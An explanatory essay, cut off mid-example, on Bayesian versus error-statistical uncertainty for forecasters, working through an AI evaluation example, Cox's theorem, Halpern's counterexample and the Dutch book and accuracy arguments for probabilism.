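# How forecasters should quantify uncertainty: Bayesian and error-statistical approaches

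## The question and the basic terms

Statisticians have two established ways to quantify uncertainty. In the Bayesian approach, they assign a probability to a claim and revise it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. In the error-statistical approach, which most textbooks call frequentist or classical statistics, they assign no probabilities to claims and instead measure how often the method that produced the evidence would lead its users into error. The philosopher Deborah Mayo coined the term "error statistics". Mayo (2025) describes the dispute in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* as a disagreement over whether probability should be used to control error rates or to express belief. People who forecast AI progress or test AI models take a side whenever they choose which measure of uncertainty to report with a result.

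### One score, two reports

Suppose an AI model attempts 20 tasks and solves 14. The evaluators want to know whether its true success rate, the share it would solve of an endless supply of such tasks, is above 50%. One evaluator tests the hypothesis that the rate is 50% or less and reports a one-sided p-value of 0.058, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for rejecting the hypothesis. Her colleague uses the same data and reports a probability of 0.96 that the rate exceeds 50%. His report sounds much more confident than hers, but both calculations are correct.

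They also share a model of how the data arose. Each task is an independent trial with the same chance of success, θ, so the probability of exactly k successes in 20 is

P(k | θ) = C(20, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) counts the ways of choosing which k tasks succeed.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as inconsistent with the tested hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis is true. At θ = 0.5, all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 successes and failures are equally probable, and 60,460 of them contain at least 14 successes, so the p-value is 60,460 / 1,048,576 = 0.058. The hypothesis also allows rates below 50%, but the calculation uses 50% because lower rates make a high score less likely. At 40%, for example, a model would reach at least 14 in about 0.65% of runs. This one-sided p-value suits the question of whether a rate is above or below a threshold. If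 the evaluator had asked whether the rate differs from 50% in either direction, the p-value would have doubled to 0.115.

The short definition of a p-value leaves out some of its assumptions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the whole statistical model, of which the tested hypothesis is only one part. If several of the 20 tasks were near-copies of each other, or if the evaluator ran the test five times and published the best run, a small p-value could reflect that rather than the evaluated model's ability.

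The colleague needed one more ingredient, a prior, which is the probability of a claim before the data are taken into account. He chose a uniform prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. He then weighed each rate by its likelihood, the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true, read as a function of the hypothesis. Fourteen successes have a probability of 0.037 if the rate is 50%, 0.192 if it is 70% and 0.009 if it is 90%. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

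P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Here H is the hypothesis, D the data, P(H) the prior and P(D | H) the likelihood. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the claim once the data are in. For a continuous quantity such as θ the same rule holds with densities in place of probabilities, and 14 successes and 6 failures give a posterior density of

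813,960 × θ^14 × (1 − θ)^6.

This curve is the Beta(15, 7) distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, suggest this calculation as one sound choice for AI evaluations with few questions. The area under the curve to the right of 0.5 is 0.961, which leaves 0.039 for rates of 50% or less.

The p-value of 0.058 is the probability that a model solves at least 14 of 20 tasks if its true rate is 50%, whereas 0.961 is the probability that the true rate is above 50% given a score of 14. Suppose a laboratory labels a model "better than half" whenever it solves at least 14 of 20 tasks. It will wrongly label 5.8% of the models whose true rate is exactly 50%. The laboratory still does not know what share of the models it labels deserve the label, because that depends on how many of the models it tests are good.

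The posterior addresses that second matter, but it depends on the prior. For example, an evaluator who has seen many similar models fail might give only a 10% prior probability to a rate above 50%, with the probability spread evenly within each half of the range. After the same 14 successes, her posterior probability of a rate above 50% is 0.73, while the p-value is still 0.058. Error statisticians consider it a virtue that the p-value does not depend on the prior. A Bayesian will reply that the earlier failures are evidence too, so a number that leaves them out cannot be the degree of belief a decision-maker should hold.

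### Two kinds of interval

Evaluators usually want a range for the rate as well as a verdict on one value. A confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated uses. One can be built by testing every candidate rate and keeping those that the test does not reject. With a cut-off of 2.5% on each side, the interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 45.7% to 88.1%. A model with a true rate of 45.7% would score 14 or more in 2.5% of runs, and a model with a true rate of 88.1% would score 14 or fewer in 2.5% of runs. Clopper and Pearson published this exact method in 1934. Other methods give somewhat different limits, and statisticians compare them by coverage, the share of repeated uses in which the interval captures the true value.

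A credible interval contains the true value with a stated posterior probability. The colleague cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end of the Beta(15, 7) distribution, which leaves an interval from 47.8% to 85.4%. He can say that the rate lies in that interval with probability 0.95 if he accepts the uniform prior.

The first evaluator cannot say this of her interval. Her 95% describes how often the procedure would produce intervals containing the true rate over many data sets, while the interval from 45.7% to 88.1% either contains the true rate or does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) traces this restriction to two meanings of probability: chance, which is a feature of the world, such as how often a coin lands heads, and credence, which is a degree of belief. A hypothesis is not true in some trials and false in others, so anyone who reserves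 the word "probability" for chances cannot assign one to a hypothesis.

### The misreading that joins them

The most common mistake with these numbers is to reverse the conditional probability. A reader sees p = 0.058 and concludes that there is a 5.8% probability that the model's rate is 50% or less. The American Statistical Association thought this error was widespread enough to issue a formal statement (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). One of its six principles is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the studied hypothesis is true. Readers make the same mistake with a confidence interval when they take "95%" as the probability that the true value lies between the two printed limits.

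In the 14-of-20 case the slip does little harm, because the posterior probability under a uniform prior, 3.9%, is close to the p-value. Elsewhere the gap can be large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a student claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets five cups out of five. The p-value is the probability of doing this by guessing, which is 1/32, or about 3%. If the only alternative to guessing is an ability to be right three times in four, and the prior probability of this ability is 1/3, five correct answers raise it to 243/307, about 79%. The probability that she is guessing is then 21%, about seven times the p-value. If only one student in a hundred had the ability, the probability that she is guessing would be 93%, but the p-value would still be 3%.

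Even people with statistical training often misinterpret p-values and confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. In another, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and about 2% of them rejected all six. That figure probably understates their understanding, since one of the six statements was that "we can be 95% confident" the mean lies in the interval, which many textbooks teach. The studies also differ too much in their questions and participants to support a single error rate. But the mistake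 appears in many groups, so when a forecaster publishes a p-value or a confidence interval, many readers will probably mistake it for a posterior.

### What a forecaster can be uncertain about

In the 14-of-20 example, the model's success rate is a fixed quantity estimated from noisy data. Testing the model on more tasks would make the estimate more precise. Both approaches were designed for problems of this kind, and with plenty of data their intervals are often nearly the same.

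A future score is more uncertain than the underlying rate, even when nothing about the model changes. If the model attempts 20 new tasks of the same kind, its score is uncertain because the rate is uncertain and because 20 tasks are a small sample. Under the uniform prior, the standard deviation is equivalent to 1.9 tasks in 20 for the underlying rate and 2.8 tasks for the new score. People routinely overlook this difference. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two independent studies estimate the same quantity with equal precision, the first study's 95% confidence interval has an 83% chance of containing the second study's estimate. A forecast needs a prediction interval, a range for the future observation, which has to be wider than the confidence interval. When the future value lies on a trend, such as next year's best score on a benchmark, the trend may also bend, and knowing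 its past slope precisely does not remove that risk.

Some events will happen once or not at all, such as the theft of a particular AI model's weights before the end of next year. To assign such an event a frequency, a forecaster has to place it in a class of similar events, which could be thefts from AI companies, thefts from software companies, or thefts of anything as closely guarded. Each class may give a different rate, and narrowing the class to this one event does not help, because the frequency is then 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A Bayesian can avoid it in the sense that a credence does not depend on a class, so he can simply state 4%. But a single outcome will hardly show whether 4% was a good forecast. An error statistician would rather examine how the forecaster's method has performed on other questions, which again requires deciding which questions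 are relevant.

### How the two approaches arose

The 14-of-20 problem is almost the same as one that Thomas Bayes, an English minister, addressed in an essay that Richard Price submitted after Bayes's death and that was published in 1763. Bayes wanted to find the chance that an event's probability lies between any two limits, given how often the event has happened and failed to happen. According to *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (Fienberg, 2006), he used what is now called a uniform prior and justified it by the distribution of the count. A uniform prior makes every score from 0 to 20 equally probable in advance, at 1/21 each. Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a fuller version in 1774 without citing Bayes, and the method, known as "inverse probability", dominated statistical practice into the twentieth century. George Boole and John Venn criticized its priors, but nobody had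 a workable replacement until Fisher, who introduced likelihood as a concept separate from probability in 1922 and formalized significance tests in a 1925 book. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson thought his tests lacked mathematical detail. They added an explicit alternative hypothesis and a second error rate, for missing a real effect, and Neyman introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. Fisher opposed them bitterly, because he took a p-value as a measure of the evidence in the case at hand, whereas Neyman wanted rules of behaviour that would seldom fail in the long run.

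Bruno de Finetti and L. J. Savage revived Bayesian ideas in the twentieth century. De Finetti rebuilt probability as personal degree of belief in the 1930s, and Savage developed this into a general foundation for statistics in the 1950s. The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended a less personal version in which probability extends logic, relying on a theorem of Richard Cox. The names for the two sides came after the dispute had begun. Fienberg reports that the first known use of "Bayesian" in print was by Fisher, an opponent, in 1950, and that "frequentist" caught on afterwards as the Bayesians' word for non-Bayesians. From the 1990s on, Mayo gave the frequentist methods a common rationale. Mayo (2024) treats Fisher's tests, those of Neyman and Pearson, and confidence intervals as one set of error-statistical tools, mathematically almost the same despite their inventors' feud. Neyman had valued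 low error rates as a guide to action, but Mayo uses them to judge what a particular result supports. Her measure, severity, is the probability that the test would have given a worse fit with a claim if the claim were false.

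## Deriving probability from requirements of consistency

In the 14-of-20 example, the Bayesian evaluator gave a probability of 0.961 to a claim about a model's fixed success rate. A critic can fairly object that the rules of probability describe proportions of trials, and it isn't obvious that degrees of belief should follow the same rules. The physicist Richard Cox answered this objection in a 1946 paper, and again in a 1961 book, by deriving the rules of probability from a few requirements on reasoning, none of which involves frequencies. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) is a careful guide to the proof and its critics.

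Bayesians still make large claims for Cox's theorem. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), for instance, presents it as mathematical proof that probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths. If that is right, a forecaster who states degrees of belief in any other way is inconsistent. Other arguments for the Bayesian approach, based on betting losses and on accuracy, do not depend on the theorem.

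### The requirements

Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, presents the argument as the design of an imaginary robot that reasons about claims. Write (A | X) for the plausibility that the robot gives to claim A on information X. The number is not yet a probability and may lie on any scale, so long as a larger number means greater plausibility. Jaynes sets three requirements:

1. The robot represents every degree of plausibility by a real number.
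2. Its reasoning agrees with common sense, at least in direction. If new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then "A and B" cannot become less plausible, and "not A" must become less plausible. A very small change in one plausibility may cause only a very small change in the others.
3. It reasons consistently. When it can reach a conclusion by several routes, they all lead to the same number. It uses all the relevant evidence it has, and it assigns equal plausibilities whenever its states of knowledge are equivalent.

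The claims must be definitely true or false, even if nobody knows which. In Van Horn's example, an onlooker sees a man called Jim sitting at a table and may be unsure whether he is over six feet tall. Measuring him would settle that, but "Jim is tall" can remain only somewhat true even after everyone knows his height. Cox's theorem covers uncertainty, not vagueness, so a forecaster has to replace a question such as whether next year's AI models will be "dangerous" with one that has a definite answer. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, credit Colyvan with observing that the theorem can fail in logics that allow a claim to be neither true nor false.

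### The product rule

The derivation starts with the plausibility of "A and B". The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough to fix it, as Jaynes (1995), in an earlier text of *Probability Theory*, shows with a stranger's eyes. A blue left eye is easy to believe in, and so is a brown right eye, but hardly anyone has one of each. Blue eyes and black hair may be just as plausible when taken singly, and yet they go together easily. The robot therefore needs the plausibility of A supposing that B is true. It does not need the plausibility of A supposing that B is false, because then "A and B" is false anyway. Jaynes concludes that two plausibilities are sufficient:

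(A and B | X) = F[(A | B, X), (B | X)],

where F is a function still to be found.

Van Horn is less sure that common sense requires this form. He considers nine candidate combinations of plausibilities and rules out five because they lead to contradictions or absurdities. Three of the remaining four merely add inputs to the two above. He keeps the simplest and admits that he has no completely compelling reason for it, though he knows of no dispute about the choice.

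By the second requirement, F must rise when either of its inputs rises, and it must not jump. Consistency adds the condition that does most of the work. Consider three claims about next year: a laboratory releases a new model (C), the model sets a record on some benchmark (B), and an outside group reproduces the record (A). Let z be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and x that of A given both B and C. The robot can combine B with C first and bring in A afterwards, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or it can combine A with B, supposing C, and bring in C afterwards, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are plausibilities of the same three-part claim, so

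F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. Multiplication and addition satisfy it, but averaging does not. With x = 0.2, y = 0.4 and z = 0.8, a robot that averaged would get 0.55 if it combined x and y first, and 0.40 if it combined y and z first.

Cox solved the equation with calculus, on the assumption that F has derivatives. Differentiating both sides with respect to x and to y, and eliminating the common term, shows that the ratio of F's two slopes must have the form r × H(x)/H(y), where r is a positive constant and H is a function of one variable. Since F rises with both inputs, H cannot change sign. Integration then yields a steadily rising function w for which w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)^r. Putting this back into the associativity equation leaves r = r², so r is 1 and

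w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

János Aczél later reached the same result without derivatives, from continuity and strict monotonicity alone, in a proof that fills eleven pages of his book. Once the robot rescales its plausibilities by w, it has the product rule:

w(A and B | X) = w(A | B, X) × w(B | X).

The rescaling is harmless because a robot that uses a different scale is still doing probability theory, only in different units. For example, a robot might score a certain claim as 0 and deduct one point for every halving of plausibility. It will combine claims by adding their scores, and w(x) = 2^x turns the addition into multiplication. On the w scale, a certain claim has the value 1, because combining A with a certainty leaves A as plausible as before. An impossible claim has the value 0. If its value were any higher, the values of two unlikely but possible claims could multiply to something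 below it, and their conjunction would be less plausible than an impossibility.

Strict monotonicity excludes the rule F(x, y) = min(x, y), which gives a conjunction the plausibility of its weaker part. This rule is continuous and satisfies the associativity equation, and it fails only because raising the larger input doesn't change the result. According to *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026), if Cox-style axioms let F stay constant as an input rises, choosing the minimum leads to possibility theory, a rival account of uncertainty, while choosing the product leads to probability. If a scenario needs ten steps and each has plausibility 0.9 given the ones before it, the minimum rule gives the whole scenario 0.9, while multiplication gives it 0.35. Most forecasters will find the lower figure more sensible, since every extra step is another chance for the scenario to fail. Van Horn reports that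 many people share this intuition but that others reject the strict requirement, and he concedes that the theorem needs it.

### Negation and the sum rule

Cox assumes that the plausibility of a claim determines the plausibility of its negation, because both concern the same question. In symbols, (not A | X) = S(A | X), where S is a decreasing function. Negating a claim twice gives back the original claim, so S(S(x)) = x.

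The product rule leaves one choice open, the power to which the scale is raised. If w obeys the rule, so does w^r for any positive r, because (ab)^r = a^r × b^r. Van Horn chooses the power that gives the value 1/2 to a claim exactly as plausible as its negation. The resulting scale is p.

Consistency now fixes S. Let y be the value of p for B, and x its value for "A and B". By the product rule, A given B has the value x/y. The robot can work out the plausibility of "B but not A" directly, as y × S(x/y). It can also start from "not both A and B", which has the value S(x). Whenever B is false, A and B are not both true, so "not B" given "not both" has the value S(y)/S(x), and B given "not both" has S(S(y)/S(x)). But "B, and not both" is the same claim as "B but not A". Equating the two results gives

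y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

Take y = 0.8 and x = 0.2. The rule S(x) = 1 − x gives 0.6 on both sides. The rule S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) also falls steadily and undoes itself when applied twice, but it gives 0.480 on one side and 0.476 on the other. The mathematician Jeff Paris proved that S(x) = 1 − x is the only continuous, decreasing function on this scale that satisfies both conditions on S. The result is the sum rule:

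p(not A | X) = 1 − p(A | X).

Bayes' theorem needs one more line. "A and B" is the same claim as "B and A", so p(A | B, X) × p(B | X) = p(B | A, X) × p(A | X), and dividing by p(B | X) gives

p(A | B, X) = p(B | A, X) × p(A | X) / p(B | X).

The Bayesian evaluator applied this rule to the 14 successes, with a hypothesis as A and data as B. The rule also quantifies the everyday reasoning that Jaynes set out to capture. In one of his examples, rain by 10 am requires clouds beforehand, so seeing clouds makes rain more plausible without proving it. If the probability of rain was 0.2 and the probability of clouds was 0.5, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

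### Halpern's counterexample

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) also derives Bayes' theorem from the product rule and concludes that every self-consistent system of inference must obey it. That conclusion is stronger than Cox's requirements imply. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011; journal version 1999), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern describes a set of beliefs that meets the requirements but cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

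Halpern's robot considers 12 possibilities, exactly one of which is true. They fall into four groups of three, and each has a weight. The robot's beliefs are proportions of these weights, with one exception. Halpern also multiplies the weights in the later groups by large powers of ten, which does not affect the fractions below.

| Weights in the group | First possibility, given the first or second | First or second, given any of the three | First, given any of the three |
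|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must turn the two middle fractions into the last one. The bottom row is an exception because, when all three of these possibilities are open, the robot moves a tiny amount of weight, δ, from the first to the second. F can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two orders. Combining 3/5 and 5/11 first gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19. Combining 5/11 and 11/19 first gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19. The two results differ, so F is not associative. Every rescaled version of probability has an associative F, so the robot's beliefs are not probabilities on any scale.

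Yet the robot breaks none of the stated requirements. Halpern proves that its F can be smooth and strictly increasing, and its negation rule is exactly 1 − x. The argument from two groupings doesn't rule the robot out because the 12 possibilities contain no three nested claims with plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. That argument applies only to claims the robot can group in two ways, and a finite set of possibilities contains only finitely many such claims. But Cox's solution requires the equation to hold for all values of x, y and z.

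The departure from probability can be as small as one likes. The correct value is 3/19, or about 0.1579, and δ could be too small to change the first hundred decimal places. Halpern conjectures that any beliefs satisfying Cox's assumptions are close, in some sense, to probabilities. So his example gives no reason to expect a sensible forecaster to reason very differently from a Bayesian, but it does undermine the claim that consistency alone leaves no alternative. Betting arguments would also rule out this robot's beliefs, since 3/5 × 5/19 is not (3 − δ)/19 and a bookmaker could exploit the difference.

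Paris had already noticed this gap in 1994 and closed it with an extra assumption. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, he requires the robot to have nested claims whose plausibilities come arbitrarily close to those numbers. The associativity equation then holds on a dense set of values across the whole range, and the continuity of F extends it to the values in between. This density assumption blocks Halpern's example, but it requires infinitely many claims. Terenin and Draper object that it excludes even a roll of two fair dice. Two dice have 36 equally likely outcomes, so every conditional probability is a fraction with a denominator of 36 or less, and there are only 397 such fractions from 0 to 1.

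### Repairs

Van Horn defends density by arguing that Cox wanted a general logic of plausible reasoning, and that nobody accepts rules of logic that have to be replaced when the subject changes. Such a logic must handle three unrelated claims with almost any plausibilities. Halpern's robot would contradict itself if it had to reason about unrelated claims with plausibilities of 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, so its rules work only for problems that stay within the original 12 possibilities.

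Van Horn adds that even a single claim can take a continuous range of plausibilities, because its plausibility also depends on background information. He borrows the argument from Paul Snow, who pointed to claims whose plausibility comes from a measurement. For example, the plausibility that a particular radioactive atom will decay within the hour depends on the half-life that physicists find for the isotope, and that half-life could be almost anything before they measure it. Halpern found a finite number of pairs of claims within his domain, but Van Horn counts states of information about them, of which there can be infinitely many.

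Halpern had already considered this way out in a follow-up paper, *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (Halpern, 1999). He agreed that the theorem holds if one set of rules covers a large family of problems, some of which supply the missing plausibilities, and he thought this fitted the outlook of both Cox and Jaynes. Adding an endless supply of irrelevant claims to each problem, such as claims about coin tosses, also makes the proof work, but the robot must then hold beliefs about events of no interest. Halpern concluded that every version of the theorem he knew of needs strong and arguably unnatural assumptions.

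Halpern also had to correct his claim that Cox had not noticed that the associativity equation must hold for all values. Snow pointed out that Cox had noticed this in 1946 and assumed it. Halpern thinks this assumption makes the theorem less persuasive. A function that is associative everywhere and has continuous second derivatives is already multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief, so assuming these properties comes close to assuming the product rule. The theorem also requires the equation for S to hold for all values, and Halpern finds it hard to see this as a natural requirement for values that no belief takes.

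His remaining complaint is that all the repairs rule out beliefs that come in finitely many grades. This matters to forecasters because some of them use a short verbal scale from "remote" to "almost certain". But a finite scale handles conjunctions poorly, whether or not one accepts density. If adding another uncertain claim always makes a conjunction less plausible, then combining eight unrelated, equally uncertain claims one at a time requires eight different levels, one more than a seven-grade scale has. The forecaster must either let some additions make no difference, as the minimum rule does, or treat the grades as rounded versions of finer beliefs. Rounding is reasonable and compatible with Cox. On this point Van Horn has the better case, at least for anyone who accepts strict monotonicity.

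Terenin and Draper repair the theorem with a more modest assumption than density. They require that a system able to handle an experiment can also handle the same experiment performed twice, in a way that fits with the first. A system that can reason about one roll of the dice, for example, can surely reason about two. Repetition then provides the unrelated claims that the proof needs, and three runs of Halpern's example are enough to reveal the flaw in his robot's reasoning. Unlike the versions of Cox and Jaynes, their proof also covers infinite sequences of exclusive possibilities. Others have replaced density in different ways, including Kevin Knuth and John Skilling, who start from symmetries in the way claims combine and obtain a version for finite domains. With a repair of this kind the theorem is sound, and the remaining dispute is about whether its premises are acceptable.

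### Whether one number is enough

Critics most dispute the premise that a single number can express how plausible a claim is. It implies that the plausibility of any two claims can be compared. A forecaster who accepts it must hold that the theft of a model's weights next year is more plausible than life around the star Sirius, less plausible, or equally plausible, however little she knows about either. Halpern calls this a strong assumption but grants that the rest of Cox's starting point is very reasonable.

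Several established theories reject the assumption that the number assigned to a claim determines the number assigned to its negation. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, one number measures how far the evidence supports a claim and another measures how far it supports the negation. With no evidence, both can be zero. Possibility theory also uses a pair of numbers, a possibility and a necessity. Other accounts replace the single probability with a set of probability distributions, so a forecaster could put the chance of a theft between 2% and 20% without giving a single figure. The derivation of the sum rule needs the rejected assumption, so it cannot begin in any of these theories.

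Shafer's main reason is that a single number represents ignorance badly. Suppose someone knows nothing about life around Sirius and treats the possibilities she lists as equally plausible. Life gets a probability of 1/2 if she lists "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if she lists "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". Van Horn replies that the two lists express different knowledge, since a person who uses the longer one knows that life requires planets. This removes the contradiction, but the answer still depends heavily on a list that the person drew up with hardly any evidence. Van Horn acknowledges that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and no agreement on which is right.

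A related worry is that a probability of 0.5 might reflect plenty of evidence or none. Bayesians have a good answer. Suppose two evaluators both give a model a probability of 0.5 of solving its next task. Both started with a uniform prior on the success rate, but the first has seen no results, while the second has watched the model solve 500 of 1,000 tasks. Both then see it solve 14 of 20 new tasks. By Bayes' theorem, the first evaluator's probability for the next task rises to 0.68, while the second's rises only to 0.504. The second evaluator holds the original figure more firmly because it rests on more evidence, and ordinary probability theory represents this with a distribution over the success rate. A supporter of intervals can still object that a person who knows nothing has no grounds for one exact distribution over the rate either, so the dispute over how to represent ignorance remains.

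Jaynes's own defence of the premise is rather weak. He argues that it is "practically forced on us" because a robot's brain must store plausibilities as some physical quantity, but a computer can store two numbers for each claim as easily as one. He also maintains that theories which only rank claims lead to the same results, although Halpern notes that Jaynes allowed in an appendix that partially ordered plausibilities might be a reasonable alternative. Jaynes wanted to find out whether a reasoner could use such numbers without contradiction, and did not believe that human minds contain them.

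Van Horn's practical defence of using a single number is stronger. A single number is the simplest option, and it works directly with the usual decision rule, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a theft that would cost $10 million, it is worth buying when the probability of theft exceeds 10%. At a forecast of 4%, it is not worth buying. A range from 2% to 20% includes the threshold, so whoever uses the range needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. Some people will see this as a drawback of intervals, while others will think it more honest to admit that the evidence does not decide the question. Cox's theorem cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes a single number from the start.

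### How far coherence goes

If a forecaster accepts the premises, the theorem requires her plausibilities to be consistent with each other. Suppose she gives an 80% probability to the release of a new model, 50% to the model setting a record if it is released, and 45% to both. These numbers conflict, because the product rule puts the probability of both at 80% of 50%, or 40%. She can lower the last figure to 40%, raise the conditional probability of a record to about 56%, or raise the probability of a release to 90%. The product rule does not determine which number she should change.

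Cox's theorem also does not determine which prior the evaluator should start with. The uniform prior and the sceptical one led to different posteriors from the same 14 successes, yet both calculations satisfy every rule that Cox derived. Jaynes's requirement that equivalent states of knowledge be assigned equal plausibilities narrows the choice only where there is a symmetry, and his further principles for choosing priors are additions to the theorem. Cox's rules do not determine the likelihoods either. For example, they do not specify whether to treat the 20 tasks as independent, although the posterior depends on it. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which applies Cox's theorem to proof in court, likewise accepts that his requirements do not specify how to evaluate evidence in practice.

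Coherence does not make a forecast accurate. A forecaster in a desert who gave rain a 90% probability every day, and dry weather 10%, would obey the sum and product rules and still be wrong nearly every day. Bayes' theorem would correct him only if his prior gave some probability to a drier climate. If he started out certain that each day had an independent 90% chance of rain, he could see a decade without rain and still forecast 90% for the next day without inconsistency.

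## Choosing prior probabilities and updating them

Cox derived the rules of probability from requirements on reasoning. Two other arguments lead to the same rules by showing that a person who breaks them loses money or accuracy. These arguments don't need the infinitely many claims that Cox's proof requires, but in their usual form they also assume that each belief has a single numerical strength.

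### The betting argument

The older argument, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched in a 1926 essay and de Finetti developed, treats a degree of belief as a price. Someone who believes A to degree 0.6 thinks $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and would buy or sell at that price. Suppose she also gives 0.5 to not-A. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets $1 and loses $0.10 whatever happens. If her two numbers added to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead, and she would again lose money.

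If someone's betting prices violate the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees them a loss. Philosophers call this set a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices satisfy the rules.

One objection is that nobody has to bet. The bookmaker might also buy both tickets from her for $1.10, giving her a certain profit of $0.10, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". So the danger of losing money cannot be what is wrong with her beliefs. Ramsey's defenders reply that the loss only reveals an inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but her separate prices for them add up to $1.10.

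This reply assumes that the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. The assumption's failure hardly matters when the stakes are small. A harder case is a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she hasn't heard that it has been proved. She breaks the probability rules, which give every logical truth a probability of 1, but her doubt is reasonable. The argument therefore shows a defect in how an incoherent person values her options, but not that everyone with incoherent beliefs is unreasonable.

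### The accuracy argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objects that a betting loss gives a person a practical reason to be coherent, when she needs a reason connected with the truth of her beliefs. He bases his argument on accuracy instead of betting losses. A simple measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

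| Belief in A and in not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.160 + 0.250 = 0.410 | 0.360 + 0.250 = 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair does better in both cases, so the person can tell that her pair is needlessly inaccurate before she knows anything about A. On a graph of the two beliefs, the coherent pairs lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent the two possible truths. The point on that line nearest to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.55, 0.45), and it is closer than (0.6, 0.5) to both ends. No other pair is closer to both ends than a coherent pair is.

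Critics question measuring accuracy by squared error. If the penalty is instead the absolute distance from the truth, both pairs in the table have a penalty of 0.9 when A is true and 1.1 when it is false. Every pair's two penalties then add up to 2, so no pair can have a lower penalty than another in both cases, and the argument fails.

Penalizing forecasts by their plain distance from the truth encourages people to exaggerate their confidence. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a person who believes a claim to degree 0.6. She expects a penalty of 0.48 if she reports 0.6, 0.47 if she reports 0.65, and only 0.40 if she reports complete certainty. Under a "proper" rule, such as squared error, she expects the lowest penalty when she reports her actual degree of belief. Predd and colleagues prove that under every continuous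 proper rule that adds up penalties across claims, for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that receives a lower penalty however the facts turn out.

Joyce's original proof started from six axioms about measuring accuracy. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of them are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Later versions, including those of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, mostly assume a proper rule instead. A sceptic can still complain that this favours probabilities from the start, because the definition of "proper" uses them to calculate expected penalties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Joyce answered in 2009 that for any set of probabilities, some body of evidence would make them the only rational response, so a measure of accuracy should not encourage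 anyone to abandon them. This is convincing for a coin with a known bias, but less so for an event with no known frequency, where it isn't clear that the evidence ever singles out one number.

### Why updating needs its own argument

Both arguments concern beliefs held at a single moment. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that a laboratory will release a new model, and a 50% probability that the model will set a record if it is released. The laboratory releases the model, and she now puts the probability of a record at 40%. Her beliefs are coherent both before and after the release. Bayes' theorem, as Cox derived it, relates probabilities that she holds at the same time. A separate principle, called conditionalization, requires her new probability to equal her old conditional probability of 50%.

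The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for it. Suppose the forecaster has decided in advance that she will drop to 40% after a release. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

- for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the laboratory releases the model and it sets a record;
- for $10, a ticket that pays $50 if there is no release;
- for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if there is a release.

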